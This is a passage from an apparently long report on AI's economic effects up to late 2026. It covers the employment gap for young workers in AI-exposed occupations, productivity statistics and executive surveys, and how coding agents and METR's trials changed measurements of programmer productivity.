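The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The economists kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not be mistaken for hiring or firing. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Payroll records are more reliable than surveys because they don't depend on what people remember or choose to tell an interviewer.

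The economists then ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. Their main ranking uses ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to the tasks in each occupation. *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides by Chandar (2026), lists proofreaders, programmers and translators among the most exposed workers, and bus mechanics, excavator operators and athletes among the least.

Finally, they compared how employment had changed since November 2022 for people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Comparing by age helps narrow down the causes, because a general hiring freeze would hurt young people in every occupation, and a slump in exposed industries would hurt workers of every age in them. If only young workers in exposed occupations fall behind, neither cause alone can explain it.

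### What happened to young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement among workers of all ages combined. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths, it rose by about 10%.

Between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Because 89 is 19% less than 110, the economists say that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace.

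The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a 19% cut in jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If more young people find work as home health aides, for example, the gap widens even if nothing changes for young programmers. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline in more exposed work.

By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in about a year. In June 2026 Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for changes within each firm. Comparing those figures with the latest 19% therefore makes the decline look faster than it was.

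Employers mostly reduced the number of young people they hired. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both the most and least exposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed. Young programmers who had jobs were therefore no more likely to lose them than before, but those without jobs had fewer openings to apply for. People who were never hired for these jobs don't appear in layoff figures, and they may not appear in unemployment figures if they go back to university or take a job in a café.

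The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands a task over or works through it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but there was no such pattern where they mostly work with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge people can learn from books, which is much of what new graduates offer. Experienced workers also have knowledge that nobody has written down.

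### Pay, and where graduates ended up

Base pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Among new hires aged 22 to 25, starting pay showed no clear relationship with AI exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most.

Workers' earnings can also fall when the pay for each job stays the same. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares new graduates by how exposed their college subject is to AI. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who goes into retail instead of programming earns less even if pay in both jobs hasn't changed. The payroll study follows pay within occupations, so it would miss this loss.

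Some of these graduates face a job market as hard as one in a major recession, according to new data described in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026). The computer science graduates among them entered the market when national unemployment was close to 4%.

### Other things that happened after 2022

ChatGPT appeared eight months after American interest rates began to rise, and shortly after a pandemic that had disrupted schools, moved office work into people's homes and led technology companies to hire heavily. Any of these could have hurt young office workers, so the economists recalculated the gap while holding each factor constant. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. The figures differ slightly from the 19% shortfall because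 the comparison uses only these two groups.

| Factor held constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

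Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. On average, the jobs most exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Building work, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. However, the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Remote work explains little in the ADP data, but other evidence conflicts with this. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used professional social media profiles and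 job adverts. Remote work and AI could both be reducing junior hiring, since managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet.

Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Holding it constant cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three factors held constant, the remaining gap could be chance. If school closures left recent graduates less prepared, employers may have lost interest in them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge a degree provides, holding education constant removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

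In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, so poorly prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation. The data can't separate the two explanations any further, partly because in each of the least exposed occupations, at most 35% of workers have degrees.

Some of the decline also happened before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to them. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. If the end of the pandemic boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

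Exactly when the decline began still matters, because few firms used generative AI in early 2023. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that some of the early decline had other causes. After they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the fall among exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024, which fits AI as a cause better than 2022 does. But the adjusted estimates became less stable when they improved their data for the August revision.

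They describe their results as correlations and say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. They found one further sign that it might be, which is that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and least in the states where they use it least. But the technology industry is concentrated in some of the high-use states, so the end of its hiring boom could produce a similar pattern.

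### Does it hold outside ADP's clients?

Compared with the whole economy, the payroll sample includes few firms with under ten workers and overrepresents jobs with high AI exposure. If large firms stopped hiring junior analysts while small ones hired more, the sample would show only the drop in hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differed most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind in the payroll data but pulled well ahead in the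 survey.

Changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that disagreement. Even so, the evidence for a shortfall is much stronger for young office workers than for exposed young workers across the whole economy. Applying the 19% to every exposed young American would probably exaggerate the loss.

### Studies that find little

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, used the government's monthly household survey to look for disruption across the labour market. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports the lab's first results, published in 2025 with the Brookings Institution. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's launch, and the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising. The lab's 2026 work, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises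 it, again found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, even after accounting for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. These results fit McCrory's finding at Anthropic that unemployment had not worsened in the jobs Claude automates most.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured their exposure to AI by how people use Claude. They found no change in employment in highly exposed occupations, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023. The slowdown was concentrated among the lowest paid, and top earners saw no significant change. This is surprising for a technology that mostly affects office work. Low pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so the slowdown may partly reflect the end of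 that rise.

The Danish study is the most serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did in America, but it did not depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing junior workers, the firms that encourage its use most should be the ones that stop hiring them. This suggests that something else may have hurt young workers in exposed occupations in both countries.

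In an American study, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger instead found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the study may overstate AI's effect if many early adopters had hired too many juniors during the pandemic. The Danish comparison may understate the effect. Employees often use chatbots without encouragement, and a firm that ignores AI may still hire fewer juniors because its customers now do the work themselves.

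### How both can be right

Most of these results can be true at once because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers in the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which is about 4% of the sample. If AI had caused the whole 21-point gap between them and their less exposed peers, it would have lowered total employment by about 0.9% over three and a half years. National figures also reflect interest rates, immigration and retirement, so nobody could detect an effect that small in them.

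Unemployment is an even weaker signal, since many of the young people concerned found other work or never started looking. Such a small group is also hard to track in household surveys. The government surveys about 60,000 households a month, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the results by age and occupation, the numbers fluctuated too much to be useful.

Yale's researchers have so far found that AI has not disrupted the labour market as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen agree, but they also examine which workers have fallen behind. The Danish study conflicts with their findings on the cause of this gap, but not on its existence. Comparing firms could miss an effect that spreads across a whole industry, while comparing occupations could attribute to AI the effects of something else that happened to the same occupations.

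### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The trend predicted about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number was about 31.9 million. The researchers think the gap comes from people "not being hired in the first place" rather than from people losing their jobs.

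White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when it was about 32.6 million. That fall accounts for slightly less than half of the estimated missing jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist only if employment had risen to the extended line. If the line were 1% lower, the estimate would fall by about 330,000.

The calculation therefore assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace without AI. That pace included the long expansion of the 2010s, when the workforce was growing. In the year to November 2026 the workforce shrank by a million, and a country with fewer workers will have fewer jobs of most kinds. But a shortage of workers can't easily explain why office jobs in particular fell behind, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023 while white-collar work shrank.

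The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly moved. This fits the payroll study, but the change is much smaller than 19%.

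RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million to help workers displaced by AI move into new careers. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. The estimate shows convincingly that white-collar hiring has been weak, but its figure of 1.5 million depends too heavily on the trend line to serve as a count of jobs lost to AI.

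### Fear as an effect in itself

AI can change the labour market before anyone uses it, if people act on what they expect it to do. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, describes how firms may change their hiring plans before they introduce AI tools, and how workers may choose to learn different skills because they expect demand to change. If an employer leaves a junior post empty because AI might soon do the work, one fewer job is available, even if AI turns out to be unable to do it.

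Expectations about AI could therefore partly explain why hiring in exposed occupations weakened while most firms were still using AI lightly. They could also help explain the Danish result, if firms that don't encourage AI use are hiring cautiously because of what they expect it to do.

A forecast can harm workers even if it is wrong. A medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's 2016 warning would have missed out on a profession that kept growing. People now giving up on translation, law or programming may be doing the same, but nobody can tell them which forecasts are mistaken.

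There is little evidence on how many people have abandoned a career out of fear. Payroll records show that someone has left an occupation but not why, and the million people who left the American workforce in the year to November 2026 include retirees as well as discouraged workers. The Elon survey's question about chatbots and career changes doesn't measure this either, because a chatbot may only have helped someone apply for a job they had always wanted.

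Starting pay is an indirect test. If young people were abandoning exposed careers faster than employers were cutting jobs, employers would have to pay more to attract them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a hint of this among software developers. Pay rose somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones, and the researchers list a shortage of new entrants among the possible reasons. In exposed occupations generally, starting pay for the young did not rise in this way. Up to mid-2026, then, fewer openings probably did more than fear to keep young people out. Fear takes longer to affect payrolls, because a student who chose a different four-year degree in autumn 2023 will not normally graduate until 2027.

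### Absorbed, except at the entrance

The normalcy prediction has held up well for people who already had a job in 2022, but not for young people trying to enter office careers exposed to AI. Defenders of the unevenness argument predicted that trouble would appear there, and one of them, Amodei, warned about entry-level white-collar work before the payroll study came out. Still, they have not yet shown that AI is the main reason for the trouble. The gap shrinks by at least half once education is held constant, and Danish firms that encouraged AI use treated young workers no differently from firms that did not.

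A hiring recovery would be the most useful test of whether the slow job market is the main reason young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. If they catch up while AI use keeps rising, the slow market was the main cause, and if they fall further behind, it was not. Researchers could determine the size of the gap sooner if they had monthly records of every American worker's age and occupation, which no public agency now collects. To determine the cause, they would need to link those records to each firm's use of AI and check whether junior hiring falls first in the firms and industries that use it most.

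## Time saved and national productivity

Workers who use AI say it saves them time, but American productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about its average pace since the end of 2019. Some people conclude that AI is an ordinary technology that speeds up a small part of people's work. Others think its main effects have yet to arrive because firms are still learning how to use it. Both views predict a small national gain today, so comparing them requires tracing how an hour saved by one worker affects national output and where any of the gain is lost.

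### From one user's saving to the average worker's

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked Americans who used generative AI at work how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without it. In late 2024, their answers averaged 5.4% of their working time, or about two hours and ten minutes in a 40-hour week.

Only 26% of workers used AI for their jobs, and the others saved no time from it. Users saved 5.4% of their working hours, which comes to 1.4% of hours across all workers, or 34 minutes a week for the average worker. The economists put that saving into a standard model of national production and estimated a potential productivity gain of 1.1%.

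By May 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for work. If each of them still saved 5.4% of their hours, the saving across all workers would be about 2.4%, or nearly an hour a week. This projection is rough because newer users may save less than the early enthusiasts did, while better models may save everyone more. It fits the economists' estimate that workers used AI in 6.3% of all working hours that month. Together, the two figures imply that tasks taking 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.7 hours without it, a saving of just over a quarter, close to what Narayanan assumed.

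Average time savings could rise a lot without better models. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and on most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people doing very similar work differ widely in whether they use it. If every American worker used AI and saved 5.4% of their working time, the country would get a one-time gain equal to roughly two and a half years of normal productivity growth. That would be valuable, but far short of the transformation Altman expects.

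### How saved time becomes output

If a claims handler at an insurance company now writes her letters in six hours a week instead of eight, several things must happen before the two hours saved raise national productivity.

Her estimate of the time saved has to be right. Few people time themselves, and experiments on programmers have shown that such guesses can be badly wrong. She then has to spend the two hours on work as valuable as what she does the rest of the week. If she relaxes at her desk instead, she is better off, but the company pays for the same hours and gets the same output. Her letters also mustn't take up other people's time. If AI makes long letters easy to write, her customers and colleagues may spend the saved hours reading them.

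If AI saves a claims worker time but the number of claims stays the same, her department finishes earlier, and output per paid hour doesn't rise until the company gives her other work or pays for fewer hours. Managers often reduce hours by waiting until somebody leaves and not filling the post, which can take years. This would be consistent with the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, although there are other possible explanations.

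Finally, the statistics have to capture the result. The main American productivity figure covers nonfarm businesses, not government, so an hour a public-school teacher saves does not affect it. It also tends to miss improvements in quality. If the insurer sends clearer letters and charges the same premiums, its recorded output does not change.

Losses at each step multiply. Say that workers save 2.4% of their hours, use half of that time for more work, and do extra work that is worth two-thirds as much as their usual work. Output per hour then rises by 0.8%. Over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's launch and May 2026, that is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year. I've invented the two fractions, but

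 any plausible pair would turn a saving that users notice every week into one that national statisticians could easily miss.

### What executives have seen

Executives can see whether time saved with AI shows up in their company's accounts. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Central banks run three of the four surveys. The American and British surveys do not pay participants, which gives people less reason to pose as executives, and their past sales and employment figures have closely tracked national figures.

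Over the previous three years, 89% of the executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen no effect on employment. The economists estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over that period. They calculated this by assigning a value to each answer, such as 2.5% for a gain of less than 5% and 7.5% for a larger one.

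The gain was no larger in the United States, at about a fifth of the 1.4% of hours that workers said they were saving in late 2024. Either most of the saved time didn't increase sales, or workers overestimated it, or executives failed to notice. The last explanation is possible, since the executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

A much larger government survey found just as little effect on jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

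Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure from a survey of 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers. On average, the executives credited AI investment with a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2025 alone and expected a 3.0% rise in 2026, whereas Yotzov and colleagues found a rise of 0.29% over three years. The two groups surveyed different executives and asked different questions, and neither checked the answers on AI against company accounts. Most executives see modest gains at best, but the surveys don't establish that the true figure is 0.29%.

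### What executives expect next

The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. British firms that planned to employ fewer people expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring less. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

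Even these forecasts are small. The expected output gain of 0.8% over three years is half the 1.6% in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, and 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity.

Executives have accurately forecast their own sales and staffing a year ahead, but they have no such record on AI, and their optimism about it may not mean much. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable connection between how optimistic managers are about AI and how productive their firms are, but it does report one between productivity and layoffs that accompany AI announcements. The link with layoffs could be arithmetic, because a firm that cuts staff while its sales hold up has higher sales per employee, regardless of what AI contributed. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention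 AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where they have an incentive to impress investors.

### The latest national figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, the rate was only 0.3%. An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year, so it magnifies short-term changes. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. The 2.1% rise over the whole year, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide.

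The same quarter of 2025 shows how misleading a quarterly rate can be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9% for the quarter, but at 1.9% from a year earlier. The bureau later raised the quarterly rate to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than first estimated. With those changes, it also raised its average for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The gain that Yotzov and colleagues found comes to about 0.1 percentage points a year, half the size of that last revision.

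An effect that small can't be detected in national data, but a very large one could be. Yotzov and colleagues contrast two forecasts. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, which would compound to about 16%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, though his figure is for total factor productivity, which measures output against both labour and capital. AI is unlikely to have added 1.5 points to growth of 2.1% in 2026, unless productivity would otherwise have barely grown. Briggs and Kodnani could still be right about a later decade.

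American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, concludes that most of the increase came before generative AI spread. The economists find that AI's effect has been small so far, but think large and lasting effects are likely.

AI can also raise measured productivity without helping the workers who use it. The companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output and earn large sums with few employees. When firms hire fewer beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced, so output per hour can rise even if nobody works any better. To measure AI's effect, economists would need to know how the same economy would have done without it, and no comparable country has gone without AI.

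### Whether investment is hiding the gains

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a pattern, the productivity J-curve, that could explain such delays.

Imagine a firm whose 100 employees each produce $100,000 of sales a year. One year, four of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9.6 million, so measured productivity drops by 4%. But the four have developed a better way of working, a valuable asset that the firm doesn't sell and statisticians mostly don't count. The next year they return to their jobs, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 6%. Sales reach $10.6 million, and measured productivity jumps by more than 10%, so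 a graph of it looks like a J. The statistics understated the firm's progress in the first year and overstated it in the second.

A fairly small amount of unmeasured investment could hide AI's gains. In late 2024 AI was saving the average American worker 34 minutes a week. If workers had on average spent as much time on training, trying out tools and reorganising their work, the net gain would have been zero.

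Baslandze and colleagues found some support for a delay. They report a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, and think it probably arises because revenue takes time to follow. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but this may be because successful firms have more money and time to try it.

Baslandze and colleagues found that AI adoption is shallow at most firms and consists mostly of subscriptions. Unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm has had little capital deepening, or growth in equipment and other capital per worker. The median firm in their survey had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, and the median planned AI investment for 2026 was $35,000. That is about $300 per employee and less than 0.1% of revenue. A column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, compares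 the current wave with the earlier IT boom.

Most firms that adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, so few can have reorganised much. This weakens the defence of the J-curve that the important investment is staff time, which firms wouldn't record as AI spending. The heavy spending is on data centres, which Carollo and colleagues say has climbed sharply, but building data centres doesn't reorganise work at the firms that use AI.

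It therefore seems unlikely that the typical firm has already made large gains that are masked by its investment. A more plausible reason to expect bigger gains later is that most firms haven't begun the reorganisation that could produce them. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's account, and it doesn't guarantee that firms will reorganise soon or gain from it when they do.

### Benefits that output figures miss

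Stanford HAI estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Economists can't use prices to measure how much people value free tools, so they usually ask users what payment they would accept to go without a product for a month, then multiply the average answer by the number of users and by twelve.

About half of American adults, or 130 million people, used chatbots in early 2026. Divided among them, $172 billion is around $1,300 a year each, or $110 a month. This is far more than most users pay, but people who depend on AI can raise the average.

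Stanford HAI also reports that the value to the median user tripled in a year, while the total value rose by 54%. Since the number of users also grew, the average value per user must have risen by less than 54%. The benefit therefore seems to have spread from a few enthusiasts towards ordinary users, a sign of deeper use that adoption figures don't measure.

Such estimates can easily be too high. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A person might also demand $110 to go without a chatbot mainly because colleagues or classmates would still have theirs, in which case each person would lose less if everyone gave up AI together. If a chatbot replaces a free search engine, only the improvement over the search engine is a new benefit. Where people value a chatbot because it helps them at work, some of the benefit may already be counted in the output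 figures.

Even at face value, $172 billion is only about half a percent of an American economy of more than $30 trillion. Counting the full one-year increase of $60 billion would add about 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth, so the uncounted value of free chatbots is too small to amount to an economic transformation.

### Small gains so far

Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that AI has raised national productivity only a little. Workers report useful time savings, but most executives see no effect on sales per employee, and productivity growth over the latest year was no faster than the recent average. This is evidence against the claim that AI has already had a large economic effect, but much weaker evidence that AI will remain an ordinary technology, because most firms have barely changed how they work.

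Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, and those results will be the most useful test. If executives report a gain of around 1.4% by early 2029, they will have been right to expect larger effects. If workers by then say that AI saves them 5% of all working hours and executives still see almost no gain, saved time is not turning into output, and waiting longer is unlikely to help. To test the J-curve, researchers should compare similar firms that did and didn't reorganise around AI in 2025 and 2026. If the J-curve holds, the firms that reorganised should fall behind at first and then overtake the others.

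## Software, where work changed within a few years

Some people think programming shows what AI will soon do to other office work. Others think it is a special case, because computers can test code in seconds and programmers build their own tools. Both sides agree that many programmers now write little code by hand, but they disagree about whether the causes of this rapid change exist in other occupations.

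### From finishing lines to reviewing agents

Suppose a website's booking form rejects 29 February. In 2020 a programmer would look for the fault, perhaps search Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and type a correction. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021 and put on general sale in 2022, sped up the typing. It suggested the rest of a line once the programmer began it, and the programmer could accept the suggestion with one key press. The programmer still had to find the fault and decide how to fix it.

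After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, programmers could paste faulty code into a chat, ask what was wrong and copy the answer back. Code editors such as Cursor then put the chatbot beside the code, so programmers no longer had to copy code back and forth.

With the agents of 2025, the programmer only has to describe the fault. The agent finds the right file, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if one fails. The programmer reads the change and accepts it or sends it back. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a blog post, dates the turning point to December 2025, just after the release of the models that Willison found reliable enough for daily use. In surveys by the software company JetBrains, reported by Uvik, the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the summer.

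A senior Microsoft developer described the new routine in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). A coding job often took five to ten clarifying prompts, and each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, for a total of about one to two and a half hours. The developer spent the waiting time in meetings or reviewing other people's work.

### How much of the code AI writes

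Estimates of AI's share of new code range from under a tenth to over nine-tenths because people count different things. Companies report figures for their own code, as in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) and TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Survey firms ask developers to estimate the share. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* averages answers from more than 500 organisations, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looks for the marks that agents leave on commits, the saved changes in a project's history.

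| Source | Period | What it counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| TechSpot | April 2026 | New code at Snap | At least 65% |
| EconoTimes | 2025 | Code that AI wrote or significantly assisted, by respondents' estimates | 42% |
| DX | Early 2026 | Code that developers merged, by their own estimates | About 30% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | March 2026 | Commits with an agent's mark, in the public projects studied | 6.7% |

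The last figure is a minimum, since programmers can paste in AI-written code without marking it. The share of marked commits was 1.6% in December 2025 and quadrupled in three months. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, and engineers approve that code.

According to The Information, Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. TechSpot reported that his company passed 90% only in 2026, and DX's figure for the wider industry was about a third of that. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the percentage was no longer a useful measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead. A program can get longer without getting better, so even an accurate percentage is a poor measure of how much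 AI has helped.

### Feeling faster while working slower

The best-known attempt to measure that help came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. One of them, who wrote about the study on domenic.me, was improving jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they used AI, developers mostly worked in Cursor.

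Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed it had cut the time by 20%.

People can also underestimate how much a tool speeds them up. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, freelancers finished a small, standard task 56% faster with the tool but guessed the gain was about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The size and even the direction of the error vary, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. This is a problem for any estimate based on such reports, including the time savings that Bick, Blandin and Deming collected.

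METR's trial used the tools of February to June 2025, and its result is now out of date. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among the returning developers and 4% among the new ones, though neither estimate rules out zero effect.

METR also explained why it did not trust those numbers. Agents had become so useful that developers refused to take part, because the trial would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. These were the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time,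 so the estimates are probably too low. Other participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

Researchers therefore changed the design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) let all participants use AI. They all had the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows how much one model improved on another for one task, but not how much faster programmers are than they would be without AI, and programmers willing to work without it are becoming hard to find.

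### More code than software

Studies of programmers' output show large gains in code and small gains in finished software. Much of the evidence comes from counts of pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared Microsoft engineers who started using agents in January 2026 with engineers who never did. They estimated that agents increased completed pull requests by 24%, a gain that lasted through the four-month study. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, and they warn that splitting work into smaller pieces raises the count.

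*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers had also adopted interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but overall app use did not increase.

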